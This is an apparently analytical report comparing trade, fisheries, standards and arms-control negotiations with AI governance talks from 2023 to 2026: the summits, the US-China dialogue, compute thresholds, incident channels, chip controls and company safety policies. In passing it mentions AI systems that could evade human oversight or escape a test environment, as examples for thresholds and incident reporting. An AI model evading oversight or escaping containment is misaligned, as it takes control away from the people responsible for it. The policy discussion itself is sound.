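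Developing countries also compared the offer with what rich countries already had. An older safeguard from the previous round had triggers of 105 to 125 per cent, depending on imports' existing share of the market. The EU could use it on 539 categories of farm product and the United States on 189. Lamy's package would have let a developing country exceed its old ceilings on only 2.5 per cent of its categories, or about 17 out of 700, though the package would also have phased out the older safeguard. South Centre adds that the duty would normally have been available only if prices were falling too.

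Near the end of the talks, Lamy proposed a safeguard with no numerical trigger. A country would have had to show harm to its food security, its farmers' livelihoods or rural development, and experts would have reviewed the duty. India was willing to negotiate on these terms and the United States was not, as Carnegie Endowment (2008) also reported. Governments can easily check a numerical trigger against customs records, but they can argue for years about harm. The United States may therefore have refused partly because it feared abuse, but faster detection would not have settled what counted as abuse.

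### Was the safeguard the real obstacle?

South Centre doubts that the safeguard was the real reason for the collapse. It reports speculation among delegates that the United States provoked a breakdown over the safeguard to avoid discussing its cotton subsidies, which ministers never reached. South Centre also disputes that a deal was close, because the two sides were far apart on many other issues. American farmers wanted access to growing markets, which is a simpler explanation for the American refusal to consider Lamy's second proposal, though the cotton theory also fits.

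Domestic politics made concessions harder. The United States had a presidential election in November 2008, and India had to hold a general election by May 2009. The law that let American negotiators put a trade deal to Congress for a single vote without amendments had expired in 2007, so other governments feared that Congress would reopen the terms and demand more from them in return for the same American concessions. This made American promises less credible, and WTO dispute settlement could not help because there was no agreement yet to enforce.

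In *The special safeguard fiasco in the WTO*, Wolfe (2009) rejects the idea that the talks failed because of a simple conflict of interests between India and the United States. Ministers had never discussed the principles behind the safeguard before July 2008, and their officials had not agreed on what it was for or which products it would cover. The ministers took incompatible positions on a question nobody had prepared properly. On this reading, the governments did not yet understand the possible agreements well enough to know which they preferred.

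The gains from a deal were also small. Press estimates at the time put them at $70 billion to $100 billion, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the world economy. One reason is that WTO members negotiate over legal limits, which are often far from their actual policies. The United States offered to cap its most trade-distorting farm subsidies at about $14.5 billion a year when it was spending only $7–8 billion. Some poor countries expected to lose from the round, because general tariff cuts would reduce the value of their special access to rich markets.

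The July collapse still fits the distributional account better than the free-rider account. The seven negotiators spent more than 60 hours on the terms of a safeguard that most of them accepted in principle, and each side wanted the figure that favoured its own farmers. But some parties may not have preferred every proposed deal to no deal. A government that expected little from the round could have been better off with no deal than with a bad safeguard.

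Earlier trade rounds show that hard bargaining need not prevent agreement. Fearon reports that the main obstacles in the last three rounds before the WTO's creation were disputes over who would make the final concessions. In the Kennedy Round, each side hoped the other would give in, and the breakthrough came only in May 1967, shortly before the American negotiators' authority expired. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let similar deadlines pass while they argued over farm subsidies, but they eventually reached a deal. This fits Fearon's argument that governments bargain hardest over terms they expect to have to keep. By July 2008, the American negotiators' authority had already lapsed, so its expiry could not serve as a deadline.

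As of late 2026, WTO members have neither concluded the Doha Round nor agreed on the safeguard. In 2015 they reaffirmed that developing countries would have a right to one, but left the details to further talks. Their 2024 conference in Abu Dhabi produced no agreement on agriculture, and the one in Yaoundé in March 2026 did not settle the matter either.

WTO enforcement has weakened since the 2008 collapse. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to take new cases since December 2019. A member that loses a ruling can now often keep it from taking effect by filing an appeal that the body cannot hear. The 2008 collapse is therefore a better test than the current stalemate of whether disputes over who gains and who pays block agreements, because governments now have more reason to doubt that others will keep a new deal.

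### Fish, subsidies and exemptions

Overfishing is a free-rider problem. A government that stops subsidising its fishing fleet leaves more fish in the sea for subsidised boats from other countries to catch. The economist Rashid Sumaila and colleagues estimated that governments spent about $35 billion on fisheries in 2018, including $22 billion on subsidies that increase fishing capacity.

WTO members started negotiating over fishing subsidies in 2001 and adopted an agreement in June 2022. It bans subsidies for illegal, unreported or unregulated fishing, for fishing on the high seas where no regional body manages the stocks, and for fishing stocks that are overfished, unless the government is helping those stocks recover. The agreement took effect on 15 September 2025, after two-thirds of WTO members had accepted it. It binds only members that have accepted it, and India had not done so by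 that date.

The agreement leaves out most of the subsidies that cause the problem, such as payments for fuel and new boats that let fleets grow too large. Members negotiated over these too, but removed them from the 2022 text to finish the rest. The agreement will lapse in September 2029, four years after it took effect, unless members agree on fuller rules by then or decide to keep it.

Exemptions for developing countries did little to delay the narrower agreement. It protects them for two years from legal challenges over some subsidies in their own waters, and most of the three-year wait after 2022 was for ratification. Exemptions were a much bigger obstacle to the rules on fleet size. India wanted a 25-year transition for developing countries and argued that nations with large distant-water fleets had caused most of the damage. Drafts offered lasting exemptions to the poorest countries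 and to developing countries with less than 0.8 per cent of the world's marine catch, but India's share is much larger.

Besides the difficulty over exemptions, India and others objected that the drafts would let rich countries keep large subsidies if they could show they managed their fish stocks well. Governments also disagreed about how to treat China, which has the largest distant-water fleet and calls itself a developing country.

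Governments need a treaty on fishing subsidies because of free-riding, and they have only half of one partly because they disagree about exemptions. The two problems are hard to separate here. A large fishing nation with a 25-year exemption would benefit from other countries' restraint without restraining itself, so its request for fairer terms is also a request to free-ride. India could reply that poor coastal fishers should not have to give up their fuel subsidies to repair damage done by industrial fleets, and both descriptions of the request can be true.

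### Who pays to switch

Technical standards separate free-riding from disputes over who gains more clearly. Like a common language for pilots, a standard for plugs or screw threads gives its users little reason to cheat, but firms still care which standard is chosen. A firm that already follows the chosen standard can carry on as before, while its competitors have to redesign their products and retool their factories.

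In *Setting International Standards* (2003), the political scientists Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe ask who pays these costs. Much international standard-setting takes place in two Geneva bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, where each country has one member organisation. European countries mostly have a single national standards body that gathers firms' views and passes information back to them. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations that coordinate only weakly.

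Mattli and Büthe argue that the European standard-setting system fits the international one better than the American one does. European firms tend to hear about a proposal early, when they can still change it, and their representatives can speak for a whole national industry. American firms often learn about it later or send conflicting messages, so they are more likely to have to switch to a new standard. International standards matter more because WTO rules require governments to base their technical regulations on them where suitable ones exist.

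This differs from Krasner's account of global communications, in which the most powerful states got the terms they wanted. The United States had an enormous market and many of the leading firms, yet its organisation at home put it at a disadvantage. The case supports the distributional account's claim about who gets better terms more than the claim that such disputes prevent agreement, since these bodies have published thousands of standards.

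### Battleships by ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships that none of them could easily afford. Governments met in Washington in November 1921 and signed the Washington Naval Treaty less than three months later. The treaty limited the total tonnage of each navy's largest warships in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with 1.75 each for France and Italy. It also limited the size of individual ships and their guns.

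The main dispute was over Japan's share. Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, and the United States offered 60 per cent. Hidden information can delay a deal, but American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and learned that Tokyo would accept 60 per cent if it had to, so the American negotiators held out. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, and Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the first American proposal would have scrapped.

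The treaty did not limit the number of smaller warships, and the signatories soon began competing to build large cruisers. In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to limit cruisers. Britain wanted many light cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones that could cross the Pacific. The conference failed, although war between Britain and the United States was unlikely and neither had much reason to fear that the other would cheat. The two countries compromised in London in 1930. This is one of the clearest cases of a dispute over terms delaying an agreement that both sides wanted.

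Japan's navy resented the lower ratio, and by 1934 its government demanded equality. Finke (2026) explains in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that any signatory could leave the treaty without giving a reason after an initial period of about 14 years, with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. Finke notes that several parties had broken its rules or their spirit by then, but still counts it as a relative success. Cheating on ship sizes weakened the treaty, but it ended because Japan openly refused to keep accepting a smaller navy.

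### Why the early Cold War produced so few limits

The evidence from the early Cold War is more mixed. In the 1950s the United States insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union before it would agree to limit weapons. The Soviet Union refused because it expected the inspectors to spy. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied that they would, Nikita Khrushchev compared them to a mouse in a room with cheese, saying nobody could stop the mouse from going for it.

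On the enforcement reading, the two governments could not limit arms because neither could safely check on the other. The agreements they did reach fit this explanation. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, for which the Americans wanted inspections. By early 1963 they were asking for seven a year and the Soviets were offering three. Similarly, serious talks on limiting missiles began only after spy satellites allowed each side to count the other's launchers.

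Fearon thinks this reading gives too much weight to monitoring, especially for the 1950s. Many American officials believed an arms build-up would make the country safer than any treaty. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each side let the other photograph its territory from the air, which could have made a later arms treaty easier to enforce. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, supported the plan mainly as a way to relieve public pressure for arms control while the United States raced ahead with its build-up.

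In a memo that June, Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military production forever, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon reads the memo as evidence of a long standoff in which Dulles accepted the cost of an arms race because he expected the Soviet Union to give way first. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose research Fearon draws on, concluded instead that most American officials preferred the race to any agreement they could imagine getting. We cannot tell from one memo which reading is right, because a government holding out for much better terms will also reject every deal currently available.

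The talks that produced the first missile limits in 1972 give the distributional account firmer support. Satellites could by then check compliance with the main limits, and the Soviet Union accepted this kind of monitoring. The hardest questions were then which missiles would count, how many each side could keep, and where each could place its missile defences. The enforcement problem had kept the two sides from negotiating these questions, and once it eased, bargaining over them became the main obstacle.

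### When inspection reveals too much

Khrushchev's objection applies beyond the Cold War. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it endangers the inspected country. An inspector who can confirm that a base has no banned missiles may also learn where the permitted ones are and how to destroy them.

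Suppose a country has ten military sites. Its rival will sign a treaty only if inspectors can visit at least seven, because fewer visits could miss a secret programme. The country believes it would be open to a surprise attack if inspectors saw more than five. No number of visits satisfies both, even if they agree on how many weapons each should have. Sending more inspectors would not help, but a deal becomes possible if satellites let the rival check compliance after visiting only four sites, because the rival gets the same assurance while the country reveals less.

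Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three settings: Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, great-power rivalry in the 1920s and 1930s, and the Cold War. By their estimate, these cases account for almost 40 per cent of all the world's arming over the past two centuries. Saddam Hussein's government had good reason to distrust inspectors, since American intelligence used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services.

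Battleships took years to build in large shipyards, so foreign governments could estimate what a rival was building without inspecting its fleet. This allowed the signatories of the Washington treaty to concentrate on the ratios between their fleets.

Coe and Vaynman's argument belongs to the enforcement account, but it also involves a commitment problem. The inspected side fears that the other side could use what inspectors learn against it, and the other side cannot credibly promise not to.

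## What governments have disputed in AI talks, 2023 to 2026

AI talks have left much less evidence than trade rounds or arms negotiations. Between 2023 and 2026, governments issued several declarations, created a UN panel and agreed on a US–China channel for warnings. None of these limits what a developer may do. The public can see who signed each text, who refused and what reasons they gave, but not what governments proposed in closed meetings.

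### Four summits

| Summit | Text | Signatories | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | None among those attending |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement on safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 | United States, United Kingdom |
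| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on the impact of AI | More than 80, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China | None of the leading AI powers |

All four texts are voluntary. At Bletchley, the harder question was whom to trust with test results. On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China backed government testing of new models before and after release. The group was made up of governments and companies. Because testers learn what a model can do, China's exclusion looks more like the inspection problem in arms control, where inspections can reveal secrets, than a response to fear that China would break a rule.

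China complained mainly about access. Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, the United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China, and China published a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed technological monopolies and exclusive groups. At the summit, China's representative, Wu Zhaohui, said that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI.

In Seoul, ministers promised to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them. Their examples were a model that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon and one that could evade human oversight. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign, and the public record does not show why.

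The Paris statement nine months later contained no such thresholds. Governments may have disagreed about where to set them or thought the science too weak. France, the host, also wanted the summit to attract investment and widen access to AI. Fear of cheating is a poor explanation, because governments could have published thresholds without binding anyone to them.

US Vice President J. D. Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He also objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. The first objection suggests that Washington saw no gain in regulation, while the second concerns the burden on American companies. Neither suggests that Washington feared other countries would cheat, since the Paris statement imposed no duties to break.

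Britain gave a different reason. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. If this was its real reason, Britain wanted a stronger text, and the dispute was over terms. But Britain also wanted good relations with the new American administration. It denied following Washington, and outsiders cannot tell how much the wish for good relations influenced its decision.

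The United States signed the New Delhi summit declaration, which emphasised access to AI and its economic benefits. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, rejected global governance of AI outright. The American signature is therefore weak evidence that the United States would accept a binding rule.

### One vote per country, or a club of the leaders?

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution. The two resolutions could coexist, partly because neither was binding, whereas A and B had to choose between their drafts because the rule worked only if their laws matched.

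In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, due to first meet in Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarises research without prescribing policy, and it does not cover military AI. Even so, the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's members in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. The American delegate said the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

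The panel cannot inspect anyone, so states would have nothing to cheat on. The American vote makes more sense as an objection to using the General Assembly as the forum. Each country has one vote there, so a majority with no leading AI developers could outvote the country that has the most. Developing countries benefited from their votes at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), where they used them to obtain reserved satellite positions.

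China wants the UN to have a central role. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new body in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which might have its headquarters there. Three days earlier, the White House had published a plan to export American AI to allies and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. A year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026).

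The two powers are each promoting their own institutions, as the distributional account predicts. But the proposed body deals mainly with development and cooperation, and it does not compete with any American draft safety rule. Much of this contest may be over customers and influence, which both countries would seek even if frontier AI posed no danger.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

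The United States and China held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement, project or new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, while Chinese officials protested against American technology restrictions. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

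During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold a new dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Negotiators could in principle trade a concession on AI for one on tariffs or farm purchases, but a trade dispute could also disrupt the AI talks.

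After the leaders met in Washington that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and says both leaders agreed to use that term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

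This disagreement did not block the deal because each side could publish its own name. The governments could not settle a testing rule this way because a developer needs to know which threshold applies.

The United States and China may have wanted different things from the talks. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi publicly called for keeping AI under human control. China's calls for stronger global institutions make Trump's claim that China agreed doubtful, but they do not show that Beijing offered to limit its own developers.

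Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November, in prepared remarks reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). He expected the two countries to share testing practices and ways of keeping humans in command of advanced models. Sharing methods is a much weaker commitment than a duty to run the tests. He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but warned against "illusions" about their differences.

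Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the two leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Without an official text or confirmation from a more established outlet, this is weak evidence of an agreement.

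Reuters reported that Bessent later described the leaders' unwritten understanding on military AI in two different ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version might restrict an automatic missile defence system, while the second probably would not. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

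The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue begins") that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. As of 4 December, neither government appears to have published a result, and it is unclear whether the meeting took place.

The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a US-China military working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on unsafe encounters at sea met in Shanghai later that month. A memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly, partly because officials in the American administration disagreed about it. Similar disagreements could delay the AI talks, so a delay need not mean that the two governments distrust each other or disagree about terms.

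### Where would a compute threshold fall?

One proposal would apply safety duties to models trained with more than a threshold number of operations, set between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. The EU's existing threshold is 10²⁵, a tenth of the low end of that range.

Some older models show how much the choice matters. A common way to estimate the number of operations used in training is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) used for each token (a fragment of text), and then by the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American model from the same year, used about 3.8 × 10²⁵. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released in 2025.

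| Threshold | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 10²⁵ | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| 10²⁶ | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| 10²⁷ | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

DeepSeek reported that V3 did better than Meta's model on many tests, although DeepSeek had used less than a tenth of the compute. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have covered Meta's American model and exempted DeepSeek's Chinese one, so these figures give a real case of the dispute between A and B. Developers have since trained newer models, so these three do not show who each threshold would cover today.

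China would benefit from a compute threshold for as long as its developers achieved similar results with smaller training runs. American export controls add to this benefit because they limit the compute available to Chinese developers, making their models less likely to reach the threshold. The United States might therefore prefer a capability threshold, or a compute threshold high enough to exempt most of its own models. A very high compute threshold would reduce testing costs for both countries but leave more of the dangerous models untested.

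The effect of a threshold also depends on which training it counts. DeepSeek used outputs from another of its models to improve V3. If the rule counted only a model's own training, a developer could stay under the threshold by training on the outputs of a larger model, including one that somebody else had paid to train. If the rule also counted the larger model's training, every developer would have to trace where its training data came from.

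There is no public sign that the United States and China have argued over a specific threshold, so the distributional dispute is plausible but hypothetical. Differences between national thresholds are weak evidence for it, because a government can choose a threshold for domestic reasons without intending to propose it to other countries.

Checking compliance would not be simple either, because a government can count the chips in a known data centre more easily than it can find out what they are computing. Even if secret training runs above the threshold could be detected immediately, a country whose models mostly fell above it would still have reason to object to where the threshold was set.

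### What would count as an incident?

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the U.S. and Chinese governments had not said which incidents would justify using the new channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

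The least contentious trigger for a warning between governments would be an AI system attacking targets across a border when its operators could not stop it. The government responsible would want to explain that the attack was unintended, and the other government would want to know. Both would gain from the warning, so they would mainly need to agree on a format and make sure someone answers.

In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary. A government may leave a call unanswered to show its anger or to avoid saying something it will regret, and the September announcements contain no penalty for not answering.

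A broader reporting trigger would include accidents inside a laboratory, such as a system escaping its test environment without harming anyone outside. If American developers have more of the most capable models, the United States would probably have more of these accidents to report. Each warning might reveal a weakness in a developer's security before the developer had fixed it. China would learn more from this version, so the United States might want to report only incidents that had already affected another country.

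Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible topics for talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He has also said that people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to the same Reuters report. A duty to report serious attacks carried out with a country's models might therefore shift more of the burden to China.

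According to Quartz (2026), Xi has presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with copies they have downloaded, so China could say it was unable to report most misuse of such models. The United States might see this as an excuse, although American developers of open-weight models would have the same difficulty.

It is more useful here to ask whether side payments would settle the dispute, because the broader triggers mostly shift the burden of disclosure from one country to the other. That burden is probably small enough to compensate for if the two sides want the same basic rule. Asking whether they would sign if they could see every violation immediately does not help much, because governments that could see each other's incidents at once would not need the warnings.

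The governments have agreed on the channel but have not said publicly what would trigger its use. They may have disagreed, not worked out the details, or wanted to judge each case as it arose, but the talks were closed, so outsiders can't tell which.

### Are chips a safety question?

The American and Chinese governments' public positions differ most clearly on chips. American officials treat export controls as a security measure that can continue alongside the dialogue, while China treats them as an obstacle to cooperation.

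On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced new controls to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

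The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule tightening access to chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury was therefore restricting chips while leading the talks on AI safety. It was well placed to offer access to chips in exchange for a safety commitment, but there is no public evidence that it did.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that negotiators should leave export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. They want a modest exchange of technical practices on shared risks such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. They also recommend that delegations include both senior officials and technical experts, because they think the lack of that mix contributed to the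 Geneva meeting's failure.

Keeping chip export controls out of the talks makes it easier to exchange warnings, but it favours the United States, which keeps the controls and still gets the safety cooperation it wants. Including them would let China demand better access to chips in return for inspections or compute reporting. China has already accepted a dialogue that leaves the controls in place, but it might refuse more demanding cooperation while they last.

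Chips may also be a poor side payment. Suppose a safety rule is worth 3 points to each country, and extra chips would be worth 4 to China but reduce the United States' advantage by 5. A deal that included the chips would give China 7 and the United States −2, so Washington would refuse it. If the deal instead included a tariff cut worth 2 to China and −1 to the United States, China would get 5 and the United States 2, leaving both better off than with no deal. Such an exchange is possible because the dialogue is part of the trade consultations.

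China may value the chips less than Washington assumes. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip it could buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own. In a Fox News interview, Trump suggested that the United States might sell China the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. China has reason to discount such an offer, because the chips would be outdated by the time they arrived and a later president could withhold them.

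Quartz reports that the United States was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most capable models. China's objections to technology barriers therefore don't reliably predict what it would do if it took the lead in AI.

Chips are the clearest distributional issue in the record, but they also affect relative power. In the Korea Times article, the Pentagon official Elbridge Colby denied that the United States wanted to strangle China but said it insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. He was not discussing AI. If the United States has the same aim in its chip policy, it might refuse any concession that helps China catch up, even if China offered a lot in return.

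### How much is distrust, and how much is indifference?

In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration on responsible use. The United States and China did not sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, gave the most direct statement of the enforcement problem there, though he was describing racing rather than free-riding. He said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

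Brekelmans was not speaking for either country that refused the declaration. It was also non-binding, so the two countries gained little freedom by refusing it. They may have worried that even a voluntary text would create expectations, or they may have disliked its terms.

In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. If he expected China to ignore the same guardrails, his reluctance came from distrust, and reliable inspection could make him more willing to accept them. If he wanted the United States to increase its lead, he might refuse even if both countries complied fully. He may also see little value in any common rule, given his opposition to "globalist regulation".

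Yet about a day after rejecting global regulations, he said that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited by Mint. He may have meant separate national rules or a bargain between the two powers. Either would fit his statements better than a UN-run treaty, but neither government has published a text that would show what he had in mind.

Monitoring has itself caused mistrust. The White House's July 2025 plan proposed exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips, to keep them out of countries such as China. Days later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and security risks in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips contained backdoors. Similar monitoring hardware might one day help verify a limit on large training runs, but a country that suspects that it could be used for spying will not want to install it.

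This episode is evidence that verification is difficult, but not that the difficulty has prevented a treaty. The United States was trying to enforce its own export controls, and it would have had the same reason to track chips even if it wanted no mutual limit. The case that verification is the obstacle would be stronger if either government had offered inspections on equal terms, or had funded research on verifying a limit it would also accept. The public record of the talks contains no offer of such inspections.

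The record of the smaller powers gives some support to the free-riding explanation. In 2024 Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya, the EU and five others formed a network to cooperate on testing AI. Other countries can use its published results without paying for tests. But many of these countries have neither frontier developers nor enough specialists, so their absence does not show that they are leaving others to do work they could do themselves. Britain committed £100 million to its own effort in 2023, before the network existed, which suggests that it expected to gain enough from testing to act early.

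Competition may also be weakening domestic rules. In the week of the Paris summit, the European Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, saying it saw no prospect of agreement within the EU. Pressure from Washington and fear of losing investment are other possible reasons, but the timing alone does not show that the Commission's explanation was a pretext.

The public evidence that the United States is reluctant to accept any binding international rule is stronger than the evidence that it wants one but fears Chinese cheating. The evidence that China wants international institutions and better access to technology is stronger than the evidence that it would accept limits on its own frontier developers. A private offer from either side could change this assessment. For example, if Washington had offered strict pre-release testing in return for inspections and Beijing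 had refused the inspectors, the main obstacle would be enforcement, whatever the two governments said in public.

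## Why AI companies struggle to agree among themselves

Unlike states, companies are subject to governments that can impose common rules on them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

Companies also face more pressure than states to avoid delays, because customers can switch to a rival's model within days. Amodei has written that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog post hostile to his proposals. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially for stock market listings in the summer of 2026, when a long delay would have been hard to explain to investors.

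### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bars rivals from agreeing to reduce output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a joint slowdown in AI development might break it. Officials mostly accept that companies may share technical information about threats, but an agreement on release dates or the pace of development is riskier, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption from competition law "sure sounds like moat-digging".

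Companies can also break the law by agreeing to do too little about safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to go beyond the legal minimum, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, a French article on the slowdown and competition law. The article also cites David Lawrence, a former official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks the law already protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe.

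AI companies have taken different positions on whether they need an antitrust exemption. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for one so that developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. These positions may be compatible, since the talks seem to concern safety cooperation and not a slowdown. A narrow exemption proposed in the Senate would cover information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control and Chinese data theft, but not the pace of development.

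Competition law may be a third reason AI companies have no agreement to slow down, besides free-riding and disputes over terms. It also makes it harder to judge how much the other two matter, because while lawyers warn companies not to discuss the pace of development, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies would have reached an agreement if they had been free to discuss it.

### A promise to pause that depends on rivals

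In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish similar policies by the Paris summit. Each would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

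Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted 12 companies with such policies by March 2026, including Anthropic, so at least four of the original signatories had apparently not published one. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described the policies as often vague and openly preliminary, but thought this was a reasonable way to start. Whether companies kept the promise to stop is harder to judge, because each one defines its own threshold and decides whether it has reached it.

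Anthropic has raised such a threshold in its own policy. An earlier version required a written case for safety once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, raised the threshold to a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one, and dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason, in which careful developers would fall behind and those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

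What remains is a set of promises that depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams:

| Anthropic's situation | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
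| Strong evidence that all competitors at or near that level have contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Competitors are close, and their safeguards are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other two and may be the usual situation if developers are only months apart. A single secretive competitor would release Anthropic from the promise in the second row. If every developer adopted this policy, they would face the trust dilemma from the race models, in which they could all be cautious or all carry on, depending on what each could find out about the others.

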